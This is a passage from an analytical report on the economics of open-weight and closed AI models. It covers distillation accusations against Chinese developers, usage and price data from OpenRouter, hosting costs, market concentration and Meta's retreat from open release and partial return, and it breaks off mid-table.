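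The amounts of text that developers collect from closed models are small compared with a full training run. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, by far the largest publicly estimated amount. That is 0.3 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens that V4-Pro trained on. A developer that distils must still pay for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. It must also train the model by trial and error, because copied answers alone don't produce strong reasoning on new kinds of task.

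Epoch AI considers copying, original research and distillation separately and finds that none is enough to close a tenfold gap. But savings multiply when combined, so three independent savings of 2.2 times each would close it. A developer content to stay a few months behind needs less.

### The accusation of September 2026

American companies were the first to complain. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them.

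The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

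The companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. They also allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory gives much weaker evidence of how much the outputs improved the models. It infers that distillation was the core of the strategy from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and does not estimate how good the models would have been without it. It also lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but all three came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later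 versions of V3, but not for the R1 released in January 2025.

Moonshot could have used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as claimed, but only in the last weeks of training. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled it on 12 June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July. By June, Moonshot had long since settled the model's size and completed most of its pre-training.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. But such data is cheap to buy. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens that were enough to train the models distilled from R1 would cost $60,000, and MiniMax's 100 billion would cost $1.5 million. These amounts exclude the cost of the research behind the teacher model, but any sensible accounting of V3's training run would exclude it too.

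Chinese officials gave two different answers. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own strength in technology, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

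The commerce ministry has a point that distillation is common and legal. The agencies accept that it is legitimate in research, but object to fraudulent accounts, evasion of regional blocks and breach of contract. The two sides were a little closer in private. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials, at talks in Chengdu in July, said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but committed to nothing concrete (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

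### How much of the catch-up it explains

The same official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert takes a similar view in Interconnects. He thinks distillation helps Chinese developers with benchmarks in particular, but does not expect restrictions on it to decide the balance between open and closed models.

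Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents shows that the practice is widespread. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects mostly improved smaller models in particular skills, so they offer little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek built their flagship models.

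Some evidence suggests that distillation is not the main reason open models have come close to the frontier. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax did over four times as much of it as DeepSeek and Moonshot together, yet Moonshot has the best open model. This is suggestive at most, because the count covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught. GLM-5.3 also improved sharply at hacking, where the safeguards on closed models block many requests, so a distiller would have found relatively little to copy.

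Still, a several-fold saving is substantial. The evidence best fits the view that distillation shortens the lag by some months for companies that could already train strong models.

### If closed developers cut off access

Suppose a field's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year. A developer that lost a threefold saving in compute would fall back by log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 years, or nearly six months. An open developer that had been four months behind would then stay about ten months behind. These numbers are invented, and the loss would fall mainly on the skills that developers teach late in training. Still, a ten-month lag would let closed developers charge premium prices on each new task for more than twice as long.

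Distillation would be difficult to block because closed developers earn money by showing their outputs to customers, and some customers will always resell them. The US agencies recommend watching for accounts that run at full capacity from the first day and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Under the second measure, a paying customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in April that detection would improve and that the abilities of distilled models might not last.

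Leading developers could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which Epoch AI lists among the limits of distillation. They would lose sales, but a developer that uses its best model to speed up its own research might accept that.

Open developers would keep some protection, because they already have the outputs they have collected and can distil one another's models with full access to their output probabilities. That would help a weak open developer catch up with Moonshot, but it would not give Moonshot a stronger model to distil. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that China can never get ahead by distilling American models. That is true of distillation alone, and the dispute is about how much else the Chinese developers can do.

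Access to chips may eventually matter more than distillation. Distillation partly offsets American restrictions on selling advanced processors to China. In November 2026 the US government said it would tighten those restrictions. If distillation also became harder, Chinese developers would need more compute for each new model while compute became harder to buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap in overall compute between the two countries has probably not changed much, but sees reasons for it to widen over the next two or three years as American companies build much larger data centres.

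### Who pays

The budgets come from unrelated businesses, so a single shock is unlikely to end them all at once. However, only a few people decide whether to continue the funding.

| Main source of money | Developers | Who decides on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes |
| Cloud services and online retail | Alibaba, Amazon | The parent company's management |
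| Chip sales | Nvidia | The company's management |
| Venture capital | Moonshot, Mistral | Founders, and investors in the next round |
| Stock-market listing | Z.ai, MiniMax | Management, and shareholders if it needs more money |
| Hedge fund | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and the fund, High-Flyer |
| Public and charitable money | Apertus, Olmo | Governments, universities and donors |

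Nvidia's reported $26 billion is by far the largest commitment to open models. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. That was a record for a European AI company, but less than half of what OpenAI had spent on R&D computing alone in the previous year. Z.ai and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent a combined $357 million on R&D computing in the year-long periods that Denain and Wu examined, while OpenAI spent 14 times as much.

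Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. An open developer with enough money could rent the compute it needed, unless export controls prevented it. The leaders' share may grow, since their revenue lets them buy compute faster than everyone else.

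Public projects train open models on smaller budgets. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo. That is about $30 million a year, a seventh of what Z.ai spent on R&D computing, though it isn't the institute's whole budget. Nvidia supplied half of it, so Olmo too depends partly on money from chip sales.

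Apertus, the Swiss national model, came out in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3 trillion trillion FLOP. That is slightly more than Kimi K2.5 took, yet Apertus never came close to the leading open models. Its builders excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, which private developers seldom do. Governments can evidently afford the final training run, but Apertus's builders lacked the years of experiments from which a laboratory learns how to use such a run. A public programme intended to replace Moonshot or DeepSeek would have to pay for those experiments as well.

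## Prices, usage and hosting in the market

By summer 2026, open models processed most of the tokens on the best-documented AI marketplace, but developers of closed models still earned most of the industry's revenue.

### What the data cover

OpenRouter runs a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. It passes each request to a company that hosts the chosen model, and it publishes weekly token counts. Those counts leave out requests that customers send straight to the model's developer or a cloud company, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1 per cent.

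The marketplace has grown since then. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that by July 2026 it was earning $140 million a year from a fee of about 5 per cent, which implies that customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it. That is still small compared with the $110 billion that the analyst Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimates companies outside China spent on generative AI in the year to June.

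OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they probably respond to prices more than a bank with a three-year contract does. Their choices may therefore exaggerate the use of open models elsewhere. But a great deal of open-model traffic doesn't go through OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, nearly five times OpenRouter's total in late July.

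Surveys count developers, so a developer who tried a small model once counts as much as one whose company spends millions on models. Revenue figures show which companies customers paid, but not which tasks they paid for or what they would have paid without open models.

### Who uses open models

Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled an average of 80 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the open share stayed below 30 per cent all year and was falling after August. This changed in the first half of 2026, as shown in this table from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy.

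| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American companies lost most of their share of traffic even as their total traffic almost tripled in six months. Open models therefore gained mainly new traffic, though some of it might otherwise have gone to closed models. The remaining 77 per cent of traffic includes closed models from smaller developers as well as open models.

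In August, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

By November much of this traffic depended on one company, DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total of 210 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November, of which two DeepSeek models handled 80 trillion, or 38 per cent. Such leads may not last, since Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in 2025.

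Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 per cent of those using open models ran them in live products, compared with 63 per cent of those using closed models. Multiplying these figures shows that about 40 per cent of all the developers ran an open model in a live product and about 45 per cent ran a closed one.

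In Mozilla's table, 27 per cent of the developers named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 26 per cent named security, privacy and compliance, and 23 per cent named the complexity of deployment, but only 17 per cent said the models didn't perform well enough. Closed models reached production more often in large companies (73 per cent) than in small ones (54 per cent), while the rate for open models barely differed. SlashData concludes that immature tools are holding open models back, because large companies could pay to solve other problems. Another explanation is that large companies want a supplier they can hold to a contract.

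Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The survey's finding about production is more credible because it is unwelcome to Mozilla.

### Who gets the money

Closed models received more than 95 per cent of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter data, which follows from their higher prices. If open models handle 20 per cent of tokens at a sixth of the price, they bring in 4 per cent of the revenue. In July 2026, open models and the smaller developers together handled 77 per cent of tokens. At the same price ratio, that share would bring in only about 36 per cent of the revenue.

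Customers also buy open and closed models for different work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found closed models concentrated in high-value tasks and open ones in cheap, high-volume work. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives OpenRouter spending figures for November that fit this pattern. Writing code accounted for 16.2 per cent of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of that money, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent. DeepSeek's most popular model handled 31 per cent of all tokens on the platform but received 5.2 per cent of the spending on code. Kimi's share shows that developers do pay for an open model near the frontier.

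Anthropic's revenue grew very fast while open models improved. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, reports that the company took in twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025, and more than in the whole first half of 2026. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June, about what Anthropic took in every three or four days during the first half of the year. The comparison understates what customers spend on Moonshot's models, because other hosts keep some of the fees. Despite this revenue, Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

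Nagle and Yue think many customers overpay. They looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Moving that work to open models would have cut average prices by over 70 per cent, and they estimate the saving across the market at $24.8 billion for 2025. They treat models with equal benchmark scores as equally useful. Since open models tend to do worse on withheld tests than on public ones, some of those customers were probably paying for a real difference in quality. Others may have stayed with closed models because switching takes work, or because they didn't know about the alternative.

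Some customers switch models when the saving is large enough. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Most companies spread their work less than the survey's "half use both" suggests. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where most companies using several models gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one. For these companies, the second model is closer to an experiment or a backup.

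### Cheaper answers, expensive flagships

Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. The dates are approximate, since GPT-4 was only about 42 months old when Mozilla took its data. Other estimates are far higher. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold. The estimated fall depends heavily on which cheap model counts as equal to GPT-4.

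The price of the newest abilities has fallen much less. In January 2025 OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, and in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 cost $50. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds the same split in 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices followed no clear trend. This would happen if open models cap the price of work they can do and don't affect other prices, but it would also happen if closed developers competed hard over older work for other reasons.

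Prices per token can mislead because some models use more tokens to reach an answer. Taboga compares what Artificial Analysis spent to run its whole Intelligence Index on each model in July.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
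| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost 30 per cent as much as Fable 5's, but running the tests on Kimi cost 43 per cent as much as running them on Fable. Kimi produced about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for all models. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest in this comparison.

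Open models can also become more expensive. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on V4-Pro permanent, but in August it raised its prices. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* reports that from 16 August a million output tokens would cost $3.96 in peak hours and $1.98 at other times, up from $0.87. The price of cached input, which is text the system has already processed, rose the most, increasing twelvefold according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

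DeepSeek's new pricing is a smaller change than it seemed, because it roughly restores the original price in peak hours. The discounted price was 6 yuan per million output tokens, which implies an undiscounted price of 24. DeepSeek now charges 27 yuan in peak hours and half that at other times. Even the peak price is about a quarter of Kimi K3's.

Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* links the increase to demand for computing that exceeded supply. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that by May, Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese clouds had already raised API prices by as much as 463 per cent, and that the fast memory AI processors use had become more than six times as expensive in six months. Anyone may host V4-Pro and undercut DeepSeek, but every host has to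 obtain processors and memory in the same tight market.

### The best model for a given budget

Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) argues that open models have lost their price advantage. Village, which sells business data and AI tools, estimates each model's capability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from what testers paid. It then sets 201 budgets, from 1 per cent of GPT-5's cost per task to three times that cost, and picks the most capable model within each budget. Each budget is larger than the last by the same percentage, so about 80 of them lie between 1 and 10 per cent of GPT-5's cost.

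The share of budgets at which an open model was the best buy fell from 41 per cent at the end of June 2026 to 3 per cent on 31 October. Village attributes most of the fall to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. The share had changed sharply before, rising from 7 per cent in June 2025 to 52 per cent in September 2025, because one cheap release can become the best buy across a wide range of budgets. The share also depends on the range of budgets counted, and for budgets from 0.3 per cent of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost, the October figure is 16 per cent, because tiny open models are the best buy at the lowest budgets.

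Under Village's method, a model that comes second counts for nothing. If an open model scores 80 at a certain price and a new closed model scores 81 at the same price, the open model's share of that budget falls from 100 per cent to zero. Yet customers would hardly notice the difference, and the closed developer still couldn't raise its price by much. A share of 3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that open models have stopped restraining prices. OpenAI may even have priced Luna and Terra low because of open models.

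Independent evidence only partly supports Village. The July test costs show that a closed model could already compete with open ones at the cheap end, but they predate the releases that Village considers decisive. On OpenRouter, GPT-6 Luna's traffic grew by 52 per cent in the month to late November, which fits Village's account. But in the week ending 22 November, Chinese models held six of the top nine places, with nearly six times as many tokens as the three American models. If closed models had become clearly better value at almost every budget, some of the market's most price-conscious customers had not yet switched to them.

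### Whether open models made AI cheaper

Prices would have fallen even if nobody had published any weights. Better software makes each token cheaper to produce, developers learn to fit the same ability into smaller models, and closed developers undercut one another. To show that open models also lowered prices, a study has to separate their effect from these other causes.

Du comes closest to a direct claim, arguing that prices began to fall faster in May 2024 because of competition. DeepSeek released its open V2 that month at $0.14 per million input tokens. But OpenAI also released GPT-4o that month at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4, and the statistical test can't separate the effects of the two releases. Du also tried many dates and chose the one with the strongest result, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than the reported probability of 0.005 suggests.

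Du's analysis of costs has a similar weakness. Du attributes almost none of the price fall to cheaper hardware and the rest to better software and model design. But the rest is everything the measured inputs don't explain, so it also includes thinner profit margins, which is how competition from open models would appear in the data.

In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power, not the cost of reasoning. If so, R1 ended that power only for work at o1's level. Du puts the typical price of reasoning models at $10 in the second quarter of 2025, after newer models had arrived.

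Demirer and colleagues use the most careful method. They compare the daily prices of different hosts that serve the same model, which holds the model's quality constant. They find that when a host cuts its price by 10 per cent, it gains slightly more than 10 per cent in tokens. That is a weak response given that the weights are identical, and it suggests that speed, reliability and habit keep many customers from switching. Because the result concerns competition between hosts, it doesn't measure how a new open model affects the price of a closed one. They also caution that they could not fully rule out other causes of the price changes.

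Share prices give a hint of what investors expected. After DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia fell by 17 per cent. After Kimi K3, Taboga finds, the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese developers of open models:

| Company | Price change, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −4.6% |
| Anthropic (futures) | −1.8% |

On this reading, investors thought Moonshot would take business mainly from companies that sell similar models and little else. Taboga doesn't attribute the price changes to the release, because company results, a wider fall in chip shares and fighting between the United States and Iran all affected prices over the same days.

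Good evidence shows that competition between hosts makes open models cheap. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Open models plausibly also push down closed developers' prices, but nobody has yet measured by how much. A convincing study would track closed models' prices before and after an open release, comparing tasks the new model can do with tasks it can't.

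### Running a very large model

A free model still needs expensive machines. The memory that its weights occupy is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits each, 816 billion parameters take up 1,632 gigabytes (GB). A host can round them to 4 bits each, which loses some accuracy but reduces the total to 408 GB. A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. The 4-bit version therefore fits on one server, while the 16-bit version needs two.

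| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | H200 servers | Memory at 16 bits | H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 284 billion | 142 GB | 1 | 568 GB | 1 |
| Example above | 816 billion | 408 GB | 1 | 1,632 GB | 2 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 1 | 2,200 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1 | 3,200 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2 | 5,600 GB | 5 |

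These are minimums, because each user's text also takes up memory while the model works on it. A host with many users or very long documents needs considerably more.

Few customers have enough work to keep such a server busy. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each processor, one server costs about $11,700 a month. The company in the earlier invented example processes two billion tokens a month, so its own server would cost $5.84 per million tokens, compared with the $2 charged by a host that shares its machines among many customers. The company would need to process almost six billion tokens a month to break even, not counting the cost of staff to maintain the server. Privacy or independence may justify the extra cost, but a customer who mainly wants to save money will usually choose a host.

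Several kinds of company host open models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out both open and closed models. Specialists such as Together AI, Fireworks, Groq and Cerebras serve mostly open ones and compete on speed and price. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also host their own. Where licences allow it, customers have many hosts to choose from. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies offering some of the same open models.

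Banks, hospitals and public bodies have a narrower choice. Taboga points out that they need documented handling of their data and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded file provides neither. A large cloud company can offer both for an open model as easily as for a closed one. A hospital that leaves OpenAI for an open model may therefore pay Microsoft or Amazon instead, which in many cases would run the model on Nvidia processors.

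### Concentration by layer

Model development has become less concentrated, though this shows more clearly when measured by tokens than by money. The number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, mostly because of newcomers with open models. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a market going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent.

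The market's 2026 level would still count as highly concentrated under the threshold of 1,800 that US competition authorities adopted in 2023. Du calls it "moderately concentrated" based on the previous threshold of 2,500. The market is more concentrated among large American customers than Du's figure suggests. If three providers account for 88 per cent of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs, as Kostanyan reported, the index must be at least 2,580, even if their shares are equal.

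Hosting of open models has opened up the most. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in 2025, and a customer can change host without changing model. The count overstates the number of independent suppliers, because some hosts rent their machines from larger companies. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which connect customers to hosts, are a new point of concentration. When Demirer and colleagues wrote about OpenRouter, they knew of no other marketplace that did substantial business with companies. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026.

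These data show little about applications, since token counts seldom record who sold the finished product. Closed developers have a strong position in coding assistants, where Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own tools together with their models.

There is no sign that open models have reduced concentration among chipmakers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, while use of open and closed models both grew. Revenue doesn't measure market share, but Nvidia clearly didn't suffer the loss of demand that investors feared after DeepSeek-R1. Large developers of closed models are also reserving computing power years ahead. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Hosts of open models can't rent whatever capacity those contracts reserve.

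## Meta's retreat from open release and partial return

Hosts can compete only over published models. Meta, the best-known American publisher, had released the weights of its Llama models for two years but stopped publishing new flagships after April 2025. It kept its next flagship closed in April 2026, then resumed open release four months later, though not for its best model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave public reasons at most stages, so outsiders can compare his reasons with what the company did.

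### Llama and the 2024 letter

Meta launched Llama in February 2023, at first for researchers. That July, Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* that the company was opening Llama 2 for commercial use as well.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and Zuckerberg published an open letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that open models would give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes his explanation that Meta didn't depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research".

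*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reports a less flattering explanation from skeptics, who thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a powerful free model. Both explanations could be true, since a latecomer that made its money from advertising had little to lose by giving a model away.

Zuckerberg had qualified his commitment to open release before Meta's commercial setbacks. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe.

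### Llama 4 and the letter of July 2025

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a poor reception. Critics accused Meta of training it on test questions, an accusation a Meta executive called "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. Meta also announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, but never released it.

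Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work. In June 2025 Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that the whole world should share in the benefits of superintelligence, by which he means AI that surpasses people in every way. But he expected new safety concerns, and said Meta would have to work hard to reduce them and be "careful about what we choose to open source".

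The same day, a JPMorgan analyst asked him whether his thinking on open source had changed. Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) records his answer that it had not "particularly changed", because Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. He expected the company to keep publishing leading open models, but gave two reasons for holding some back. Some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and real superintelligence would raise its own safety concerns. Earlier in the call he had reported good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2.

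So in July 2025 Meta announced caution about future models and more work on Llama. It did not announce an end to open release or say that its next flagship would be closed. Journalists inferred more:

- Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, treated the wording as a sign that Meta was changing its release plans.
- Nolan thought Meta might be preparing to scale back open release.
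- A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" after Llama.

They turned out to be right about the next flagship, though their evidence at the time was little more than one sentence. Zuckerberg answered investors accurately about the past but avoided the important question of whether the flagship would stay open.

### A closed flagship

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. The model was available in the Meta AI app and on Meta's website, and Meta offered selected users a private API preview (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026)). Fortune (2026) noted that this limited access made the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta still named Llama 4 Maverick as its previous model, so Llama 4.1 and 4.2 were apparently never released.

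From the first day, Meta presented the change as temporary. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, and Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* quotes an Axios report that Meta also planned to publish a version of Muse Spark.

In May, Wang said that Meta's safety checks had made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. Meta's published tests partly support this. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them.

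Those safeguards depend heavily on keeping the weights private. Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitors its own service for users who keep making them. Someone with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away and run the model where Meta can't monitor it. Only the data filtering would still offer some protection.

However, Meta did not test what would happen if it published the weights. It left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights. The tests therefore justify a closed release but don't show that an open one would have failed. Wang may have had other results that Meta has not published.

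The extra danger from an open release also depends on what people can already download. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the hardest steps in making and using such weapons. A higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

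An existing open model did better than Muse Spark on the biological test and equally well on operational execution. On these figures, publishing Muse Spark would have added mainly to the chemical risk. Muse Spark's scores may be too low, because Meta tested it with its trained refusals in place. Hacking gave Meta less reason to keep the weights private, because Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

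### The return in August and October

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distilling Muse Spark, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Glimmer above Llama 4 Maverick on an index of openness, because Glimmer has a more permissive licence and Meta disclosed more about its methods.

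The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he argued that distributing superintelligence widely would make it safe, because people and institutions could check one another. He thought the greatest danger would come from leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new laboratory was up and running. By writing "resume", he conceded that Meta had stopped. A year earlier, he had told investors that its thinking had not particularly changed.

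Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model then on the market, within the next few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Muse Spark Open came out more than nine weeks after that promise, on 15 October, 71 days after the closed version 1.2. Its licence limits commercial use. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which is why Meta could advertise that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

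Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In Meta's own table, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scores higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 85.0 to Muse Spark Open's 76.4. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. By early December, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model on the index that Raschka uses.

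Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta has given no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't measure how far its open model trails its closed one.

| Model | Released | Weights |
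|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open |
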